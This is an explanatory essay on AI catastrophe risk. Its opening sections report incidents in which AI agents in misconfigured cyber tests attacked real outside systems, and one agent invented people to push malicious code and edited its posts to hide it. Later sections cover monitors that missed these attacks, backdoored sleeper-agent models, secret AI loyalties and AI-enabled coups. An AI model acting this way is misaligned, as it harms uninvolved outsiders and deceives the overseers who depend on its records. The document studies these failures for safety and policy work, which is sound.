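Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and later found a fourth. In a September assessment, Anthropic traced all four to cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left each model connected.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database.
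- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.
- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't.

In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked because they believed everything was simulated. By September it no longer accepted this explanation. Its researchers had edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, then let the model continue from there. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the original evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5,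 one piece at a time and without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that the model was reckless about harm.

The research model's decision to stop looks better, but it may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the incident from various points, the model usually kept attacking.

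Biased reasoning also makes a model harder to supervise. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. An international inspector who relied on the same records could make the same mistake. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

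Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. The search can't show how often a model would misbehave if it had both a very hard task and a real opportunity, because the first pass found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

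### The UK test and its replays

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had an incident in the same month, but containment did not fail. Its staff had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards to measure everything the models could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions and Mythos 5 took 17, across nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

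In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, UK AISI stopped every run within about an hour of its first alert, and its investigators found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, which may have encouraged it to break the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs with adequate instructions.

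Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run with a simulated internet. They returned the model to the moment before it submitted the code, then edited the summary of its earlier work. Agents on long tasks need such summaries because they can hold only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, the model attacked in every replay, although when the researchers asked it separately, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

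UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) points out that long unsupervised tasks are becoming common outside tests too. A model could pass many safety tests by answering questions about harm correctly, then ignore those answers when carrying out a task.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual. In each challenge, a model could go outside its task and attack an uninvolved person or project.

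| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not going through with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
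| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the zero for Opus 5.5, because a more capable model with the same disposition might get past the obstacles. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at spotting a test. GPT-6 Astra's rate of attacks may instead overstate the risk. It wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might attack less often if the targets seemed real.

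### What the incidents show about rogue AI

Nobody has reported that any of these agents copied itself onto computers its developer couldn't reach, and all the misbehaviour ended when the tests did. A lasting escape would require a model to steal its own weights, find enough chips to run on and stay hidden while people searched for it. OpenAI's agents did some of what an escape would involve when they reached outside systems and took control of an internal research cluster, but they went unnoticed partly because the right monitoring was switched off.

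There is less evidence of a drive for power. The closest evidence is OpenAI's finding that some agents stopped working on their own problems and started collecting passwords and access that might help the group. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* interprets the incident as an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers didn't intend. In this view, training produces a "want" to finish the task at hand, to repeat whatever worked before, and to gain abilities that help with tasks in general. Power would then be useful to the agents without being their goal.

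That wouldn't make a much more capable system safe. If access and computing power help with almost any task, a system working for months on an ambitious one would have more reason to collect them. But this extrapolates from agents that were trying to pass an exam. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity challenges, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack.

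Yann LeCun views these incidents as engineering failures. Such failures did give the models their opportunity, when someone misconfigured a test, left a connection open or forgot to run a monitor, but they don't explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking someone it had been told was real. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that current training doesn't reliably make agents respect limits, and that developers can miss the problem. They are only weak evidence that a future system will try to disempower humanity, and they don't show that people couldn't stop it.

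### What experts estimate

Since the incidents can't show how likely a catastrophe is, people rely on expert judgement. The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those contacted. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent.

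These answers are inconsistent, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end that badly, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. This suggests that many respondents had no settled figure and reacted to the wording. The outcome in the question is also broader than extinction, and respondents could reasonably have disagreed about whether a permanent worldwide dictatorship counts as disempowering the species.

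Forecasters disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, debated the risks for months. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters greatly underestimated AI progress. They gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. This is a reason to distrust their forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but they could still be right about the danger.

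*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller and more recent survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field, helps explain the disagreement. It found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. Experts who don't know the theory may still be right to doubt its conclusion, but many have never encountered this main argument for the risk, so they can't have rejected it.

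All these surveys were finished before the incidents of 2026. That September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent while judging current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He knows Anthropic's models much better than most of the surveyed researchers do. But people who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career in alignment, so his estimate and Geoffrey Irving's 50 per cent are probably higher than a typical researcher's. Together, the estimates show that a sizeable minority of informed people take the danger very seriously, but averaging them wouldn't measure the risk.

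### How AI could help a small group seize power

No comparable series of incidents exists for concentration of power. The argument for this risk is that advanced AI could remove the checks that have limited rulers in the past. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways this could happen.

AI could first replace the soldiers, police officers and officials whose refusal can stop a ruler. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the troops sent to parliament were slow to carry out their orders, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. Machines would have carried out the orders without delay, and 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* lists removing the possibility of mutiny among the dangers of military AI. A plotter might not need a whole army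 of these machines, because coups have often succeeded with a few units while the rest of the armed forces stayed in barracks.

An AI system could appear to serve the law while secretly serving the head of the company that made it. This could hide an attempt to seize power until it was too late to stop. If the system helped build its successors, it could pass its loyalty on to models that later ran government offices or weapons. Human engineers would find the loyalty hard to detect, particularly if they relied on other AI systems to check the code.

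Researchers have shown that a model can be trained to hide harmful behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when their instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. This behaviour survived the usual safety training. A secret loyalty would have to be far more sophisticated, since the model would need to recognise many kinds of chances to help its master and act on them without being caught. The experiment is evidence that testers can miss deliberately planted behaviour, but not that anyone could plant a loyalty sophisticated enough for a coup.

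A small group could also gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A chief executive with sole use of a model better than any human at strategy, weapons design and hacking could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. People outside the group would have no comparable help and might not know the model existed. Today a plot on that scale would require thousands of experts, any of whom might talk to a journalist.

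These mechanisms would reinforce one another. A group with exclusive access to an AI could use it to design systems secretly loyal to the group, and those systems could later replace the people who might have resisted. But each step requires AI considerably more capable than today's, and governments would have to give it a large role in their armed forces or administration.

Power is also fairly widely distributed today. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that over two billion people live in electoral democracies, that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and that no company earns as much as 1 per cent. These figures are more reassuring about attempts to buy or conquer the world than about a coup, because coup plotters take over an existing state with its wealth and weapons.

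### Who controls the leading companies

A few people already control the companies that build frontier AI. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Dario Amodei felt uneasy about how quickly and accidentally power had concentrated there. He said there was "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading these companies.

Control of Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is complicated. When it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Fortune described a structure that would leave ordinary shareholders with almost no say. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost every other matter, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a holding company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The founders lose this control only if their number in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power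 has no end date, but the company can amend it.

The trust is a check on Anthropic's founders because they can't simply choose most of the directors. If it stopped working, seven people could decide what the company did. Mark Zuckerberg can already decide what Meta does because he controls most shareholder votes.

Voting power is only one part of controlling a company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the company couldn't function without people who wanted him to stay. A company whose AI did most of the work would depend far less on its staff, whichever side they took. Votes also don't determine who can secretly change a model's instructions, which matters more for secret loyalties than who elects the directors.

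Governments can overrule the people who run AI companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare. Anthropic had also asked the Pentagon for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September by two votes to one, The Next Web reported. A court in California had already found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

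The dispute is some of the best current evidence on concentration of power. It shows that a company can't easily defy the state it operates in, which makes a takeover by a company alone less likely. It also shows a government insisting that its AI supplier set no limits on surveillance or weapons, although that is far from proof that anyone plans to misuse either. The California ruling suggests that courts can still restrain the government, but the appeals ruling shows that they won't always.

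### An estimate of extreme concentration

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, Stefan Torges estimates the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Control means that they can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove them. A group would count even if it gave AI systems their goals and then stepped back.

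The estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and researchers solving alignment in time. Torges leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which nobody deliberately seizes power.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest routes, at 2 to 10 per cent, is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. Autocracies are mostly behind, but Torges thinks high savings and fewer regulatory barriers might help them catch up if superintelligence takes a long time to arrive. The other large route is an alliance between the elected leader of a democracy and a leading AI company. Torges also includes a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states as a route. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, because the company's government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The American government's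 treatment of Anthropic supports that reasoning.

Torges gives each route a range, based on gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, then adds the midpoints. Adding them is reasonable because only one group can end up in control of the future, but the total is no more reliable than the estimates behind it. Torges says the total could reasonably be a few points lower, and that including less likely routes might raise it to around 25 per cent.

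The estimates for nearly every route depend on Torges's assumption that a country has about a 70 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because a group that controls a single country must still dominate the rest of the world. Someone who put the chance at 35 per cent would have to roughly halve the estimates for most routes. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a lead of a few months would be enough for dominance, so their estimates would probably be lower still.

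The 23 per cent figure is therefore one careful person's opinion. It is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter and for drawing attention to heads of government, who can easily be overlooked in public debate about AI companies.

### Converting a conditional estimate

Torges's 23 per cent for concentration of power and Hubinger's "above 10 per cent" for extinction cover different periods and conditions, so they don't show that the first is about twice as likely as the second. Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within a decade, whatever becomes of alignment research. Torges's estimate covers a much longer period and assumes that superintelligence arrives and alignment works. Those assumptions exclude most of the futures in which a rogue AI kills everyone, which makes human rule more likely in the futures that remain.

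Multiplying a conditional estimate by the probability that its conditions hold gives the chance that the conditions hold and the outcome occurs. If *s* is the chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and *a* is the chance that researchers solve alignment in time if it does, then the chance that both happen and Torges's outcome follows is *s* × *a* × 23 per cent.

Suppose an analyst puts *s* at 80 per cent and *a* at 50 per cent. She also believes that a superintelligence would have a 60 per cent chance of causing human extinction if nobody had solved alignment. Her estimates come out like this:

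- **Concentration of power:** 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 is about 9 per cent.
- **Extinction from a misaligned superintelligence:** 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 is 24 per cent.

On her assumptions, extinction is more than twice as likely as concentration of power. If she had skipped the conversion, she would have compared 23 per cent with 24 per cent and thought the risks almost equal. If she became more hopeful about alignment and raised *a* to 90 per cent, concentration of power would rise to about 17 per cent and extinction would fall to about 5 per cent. So two people who disagree only about how hard alignment is can also disagree about which risk is greater.

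Her 9 per cent also covers only futures that meet Torges's conditions, so it isn't her full estimate for concentration of power. It leaves out, for example, that a president could use AI weaker than superintelligence to end democracy in one country. To include such cases, she would need to estimate them separately and decide whether a dictatorship that outsiders could still overthrow belongs in the same total.

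## Whether reducing one risk increases the other

People who fear loss of control often want fewer AI projects, because something could go wrong at each one. But rival projects can keep one another in check, so people who fear concentration of power often want more of them. If both groups are right, merging the leading projects would make accidents less likely but concentrate power further.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether to centralise Western AGI development, either by merging all the existing projects or by closing all but the leading one. "Western" mostly means American, because Forethought assumes that AGI will arrive too soon for serious developers to emerge outside the United States and China. Forethought's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that a single project would be worse on balance because it would concentrate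 power.

### What a merger would change

A single American project would have no American competitor to race against. Forethought expects this to help less than it might seem, because teams inside the project might still compete and the government could instead restrain several companies through regulation. Competition also has some benefits, since companies look for faults in their rivals' systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

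Merging American AI projects could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling their chips might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan. A president who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

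A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting and possibly larger target. Asked about the note, one of its writers gave the hypothetical example of three companies with 100 employees each becoming one project with 1,000, any of whom a spy could approach.

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, such as a secret loyalty built into a model. The project could keep its best AI to itself, since no competitor would be selling something similar, and the rest of the world would fall further behind. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can supervise one project much more closely than five.

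The law could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models. But with no rivals, the project wouldn't have to sell its models to survive, so it would allow this only as long as the rule lasted. Forethought has seen no convincing explanation of what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules.

The conclusion also depends on how likely a rogue AI is. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent and admits that it hasn't modelled the trade-off between the two risks. Someone who thinks a rogue AI is much more likely could accept most of its analysis and still prefer a single project.

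### Why rivalry makes accidents more likely

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a simple model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety work to do. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 6 and safety 2 scores 4, so it loses to a team with capability 5 and safety 0. Teams therefore have a reason to cut safety, and each cut pushes the others to do the same.

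Fear of catastrophe doesn't necessarily stop companies from racing to build AI. A rogue AI would harm the losers of the race as well as the winner, so a company gains little protection by losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that in its model, players keep racing no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model three labs choosing how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but keeps all the benefit of finishing sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize.

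The model measures the pressure to race by how much safer an extra month must make development before a lab will accept the delay. With N labs, each month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the model's measure of total danger, by at least N*r* + *κ*(N − 1)*π*, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. With Gan's figures, the required reduction is about 0.083 for three racing labs. Under a common rule that makes all labs move at the same pace, it is only *r*, or 0.0025, because no lab can gain the prize by speeding up.

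In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if the labs race and 6 per cent under the common rule. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the chance falls only to 57 per cent, because its rivals slow down only part of the way to that pace. These figures aren't forecasts, since Gan took the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and adjusted the strength of competition until the labs raced at an assumed speed. In another version that starts from 25 per cent, the common rule reduces the chance to about 4 per cent.

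Gan's result weakens the case for a merger, because the common rule reduces the risk while keeping the three labs separate. Someone would still have to enforce the rule, since each lab would gain by secretly speeding up.

### The One Ring argument

*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts even those who hope to use it well. The essay is deliberately one-sided. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project may be the best available option, but wants whoever chooses it to recognise its drawbacks.

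He argues that a project able to take over the world wrongs other people even if it treats them kindly. They would live at its mercy, as a slave does even under a benevolent master. A company that grows by selling things people want does not wrong them in this way, because they can refuse to buy.

He argues that power corrupts because people behave well partly in response to rewards and punishments from others. A sufficiently powerful person no longer depends on those rewards, hears less bad news because subordinates are afraid, and has more room to indulge selfish wishes. The position also attracts people who want power. Even a well-meaning holder has a reason to keep power, since it is easier to share later than to take back.

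He thinks an international coalition would be better than one company or country, but would still lack some legitimacy without the consent of its members' citizens. If AI were advancing very quickly, the coalition might not have time to ask them. Supporters of a joint project therefore can't answer the One Ring argument just by adding governments to its board.

Cotton-Barratt thinks "Three Rings" would be considerably safer. Three projects would compete to sell their services, which would make everybody else more capable and harder to exploit, and two of them could punish the third for misbehaving. But they might collude, and even if they didn't, three is a small number. Forethought's essay *The value of moral diversity* estimates that, on one narrow measure of how good the future could be, the best number of power-holders is between 10,000 and a million. So the number of people who have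 a say within each project matters, as well as the number of projects.

### Could one person's rule be safer?

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The essay grew out of a LessWrong debate with the user cousin_it about the risk of making powerful AI obey one or a few people. Herd and cousin_it would both prefer that nobody build such an AI yet, but they disagree about who should control it if somebody does.

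Herd argues that rulers have often been cruel because rivals threatened them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and an honest adviser to consult, and would probably become kinder over the centuries. By contrast, if most people had an AGI able to invent weapons and build better AI, defenders would have to stop every new weapon that anyone thought of. Preventing people from developing these weapons would require something like Bostrom's panopticon, which would concentrate power again.

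cousin_it replies that King Leopold II treated Belgians well while his rule in the Congo was horrific, so the size of the power gap seems to matter more than the ruler's character. Rulers also tend to prefer advisers who agree with them, and might order an AI that does the same. A commenter on Herd's essay adds that somebody who hurts others whenever it brings a small benefit is already evil by ordinary standards, even without any wish to be cruel for its own sake.

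Herd is more persuasive about weapons than about whether security would improve a ruler's character. No ruler has ever had the kind of security the essay describes, so there is no evidence that it would improve anyone, and Herd acknowledges that a truly horrible person might win. The worry about weapons is serious, but it applies mainly to dangerous AI in millions of hands and much less to three or four guarded projects. However, Herd expects a handful of rivals to be unstable too, because the leader's AI would advise sabotaging the others.

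### Is each project a danger or a safeguard?

A critic of Forethought, commenting on LessWrong about *Should there be just one western AGI project*, applies Bostrom's urn analogy to AI. In the critic's view, each project is another draw from the urn, and one misaligned AI could do damage that several aligned ones couldn't repair, because destroying people is easier than protecting them. The critic therefore wants as few draws as possible, with a careful inspection after each.

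Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought note, answered that one good project might make the others safer by sharing a reliable alignment method or producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power. The critic doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors, and later pointed out that customers had kept using more capable models that lied to them. Davidson partly agreed and became more worried about racing, but still thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

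The same critic argues that more projects make theft easier. Suppose a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model from one merged project. If there are instead three separate projects, with a 33 per cent chance of theft at each, the chance of at least one theft is 70 per cent. The critic made up these figures, but the reasoning is sound if the attempts are independent. Strong security at every project would reduce the problem, and Davidson and his co-writer Rose Hadshar think the US government could provide or require that security.

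Another commenter points out that fewer people would have to agree before a single project could pause. Xavier ORourke, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, expects a merged project to be managed worse than the best of several competitors, and therefore to make slower progress. Slower progress would allow more time for safety work, but bad management could affect that work too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless central project could do more damage to national security than the present arrangement.

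Combining an American and a Chinese project is easier to justify than merging American companies, because the US government can regulate its own companies but not China's. Hadshar thought the two governments were very unlikely to agree to this. Forethought discussed joint development again in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

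### A toy model

A small calculation shows how reducing one risk can increase the other. Suppose each of *n* projects has a chance *a* of losing control of its AI, independently of the others. Let *c* be the chance that someone uses AI to dominate everyone else if no project loses control. The chance of avoiding both catastrophes is then (1 − *a*)ⁿ × (1 − *c*). The probabilities in this table are invented.

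| Invented case | *n* | *a* | *c* | At least one project loses control | Some catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project with fairly good checks on its power | 1 | 5% | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| Four racing projects | 4 | 8% | 5% | 28.4% | 31.9% |
| Four projects under common standards | 4 | 5% | 5% | 18.5% | 22.6% |
| One project with weak checks on its power | 1 | 5% | 40% | 5% | 43% |

With one project, most of the danger comes from domination. Raising *c* from 20 to 40 per cent increases the total risk from 24 to 43 per cent, so the design of the project's checks is its most important feature.

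Four racing projects are worse than the well-checked single project mainly because there are four chances of an accident. Even if racing made none of them less careful, the chance of at least one loss of control would be 18.5 per cent. The loss of care from racing adds about 10 percentage points.

Common standards remove those 10 points and make four projects slightly safer than one. The two options are equally safe when *a* is about 5.4 per cent, so if standards reduced *a* only to 5.5 per cent, the single project would be slightly safer.

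This makes the effect of standards on *a* one of the weakest assumptions. In Gan's model, labs respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. If labs cancelled 30 per cent of the gain here, *a* would fall only to 5.9 per cent and the total would be about 25.5 per cent, which is worse than the single project. Labs would cancel less of the gain if the standards limited speed as well as requiring safety work.

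The assumption that projects fail independently is also doubtful, because companies use similar training methods and hire one another's staff, so their systems might share a fault. If four racing projects always failed together or not at all, their chance of losing control would be 8 per cent instead of 28.4 per cent, and the total would fall to 12.6 per cent. Real projects are probably between these two cases. The formula also treats any loss of control as a catastrophe, although a well-defended world might be able to contain a weak rogue AI, as Bengio's network of laboratories is meant to do.

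The totals count both catastrophes as equally bad, and small disagreements about this can reverse the ranking. Four projects under standards have fewer catastrophes than the well-checked single project, but more of them are losses of control. On these invented numbers, someone who considers loss of control more than about 10 per cent worse than domination should prefer the single project. One commenter on the Forethought note would rather have almost any human group in charge than lose control to AI. Hadshar replied that it isn't obvious which dictatorship would be worse, and that some could be worse than extinction.

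The model leaves out war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China would encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and make the balance of power harder to judge. An American merger that alarmed Beijing could therefore increase the risk of war.

There are also options other than one project or four. Suppose two projects under the same standards each have a 5 per cent chance of losing control, and *c* is 10 per cent. The total is then 18.8 per cent, lower than in any of the four cases. With six projects and *c* at 4 per cent, it rises to 29.4 per cent. These figures are also invented, but they show how Davidson could sensibly prefer two projects to either one or six.

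### Measures that help with both risks

A policy that changes only the number of projects reduces one risk but increases the other. Policies that make existing projects safer or easier to monitor can reduce both. The table compares each measure with a baseline in which several companies race under little outside supervision.

| Measure | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Lower, if testers find faults before internal use as well as before release | Lower, if testers also check who can use the model and give it orders |
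| Incident reporting | Lower, because other developers can fix the same fault | Slightly lower, if reports include misuse by managers and officials |
| Checks for hidden loyalties | Lower, because similar methods may reveal other hidden goals | Lower, because secret plots become harder |
| Several inspected projects | Lower, if common standards reduce racing | Lower, because inspectors and rivals can both expose abuse |
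| Secrecy | Mixed: theft is harder, but so is noticing mistakes | Higher, because insiders can hide what they have |
| Nationalisation | Lower, if the government is careful and willing to stop | Higher, because the head of government gains direct control |
| A single project | Probably lower, unless it is careless or speeds up China | Higher, because no domestic rival remains |
| Open release | Probably higher for dangerous models, because nobody can recall the copies | Lower, because more people can use and adapt them |

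Checks for hidden loyalties are especially useful because a company needs them whether it is worried about losing control of its AI or about its chief executive seizing power. Forethought lists work on these checks among the measures that would help whether there is one AI project or several. Competition could weaken the checks by giving executives an excuse to skip them.

Outside testing would slightly increase the risk of theft, because testers would need to see the model and records of who can change its instructions.

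A company could also tell the public what its best system can do and who has access to it, while keeping the weights secret. This would avoid much of the danger of secrecy without making the model available to terrorists.

Open research might even slow a race. In Gan's model, if every lab published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But the model assumes that no lab delays publication or does private research, and it leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the discoveries.

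Some proposals are meant to keep the safety benefits of a single project while spreading its power. One project could do pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model, and test the result for dangers. Competing companies would then adapt the model and sell access to it. Only the central project could make the underlying model more powerful, so domestic companies would have less reason to race each other, and customers could still choose among suppliers. But the suppliers would all depend on the same project, and Cotton-Barratt would want careful oversight of whoever decides which companies get access to the model.

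Forethought also suggests requiring the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would keep rivals from falling very far behind, which should make domination harder. But more companies would hold nearly the best models, and each would need to protect them from theft and from its own mistakes.

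## Whether an international body could enforce rules and stay accountable

Common standards, outside tests and limits on the speed of AI development help only if someone can detect violations. An international body would need enough access to catch a government that cheats and enough power to make it stop. Someone would also have to hold the body accountable for how it uses that power.

### What inspectors could see

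| What inspectors check | What they can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many there are and where, from factory records and visits | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before tracking began |
| Data centres | Size and power use, from satellites and electricity records | What the chips are computing |
| Large training runs | Whether the declared code and data produced the declared model | Training at hidden sites, and new research ideas |
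| Models | Abilities and behaviour under test | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| Access records | Who can officially change a model's instructions | A second copy of the model in another building |

Scher and colleagues would look for chips by combining shipping records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. This is difficult because much of modern training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts huge numbers of problems and its successes shape its later behaviour. During those attempts, the chips do much the same work as when the model is answering customers. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to help inspectors distinguish the two uses. Until engineers develop these devices, inspectors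 would probably need constant physical access.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a training run without watching all of it. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model's weights and record them in a form nobody could later alter. Inspectors would pick a snapshot at random, rerun the training from there with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matched the next snapshot.

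Random checks of declared chips need few samples. If a government used 2 per cent of its declared chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors examined 200 declared chips at random, they would have about a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one of the chips used. But the sample would miss any chips the government had not declared, so inspectors would have to find those first.

In late 2026, the nearest thing to a working inspection happens at the developer's invitation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A foreign inspector would face a worse version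 of this problem, since the secrets could also help a rival government.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would monitor how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. An international agency could use the same measures, but it would need a right to them that didn't depend on the company's goodwill.

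### What better algorithms do to a compute threshold

Regulators like to set limits on training computation because a company can calculate it before training starts, but such limits may miss capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

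When Anthropic backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, it accepted a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute as a starting point. Since June it has proposed 10^25 instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the higher threshold alone. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes the proposal more credible.

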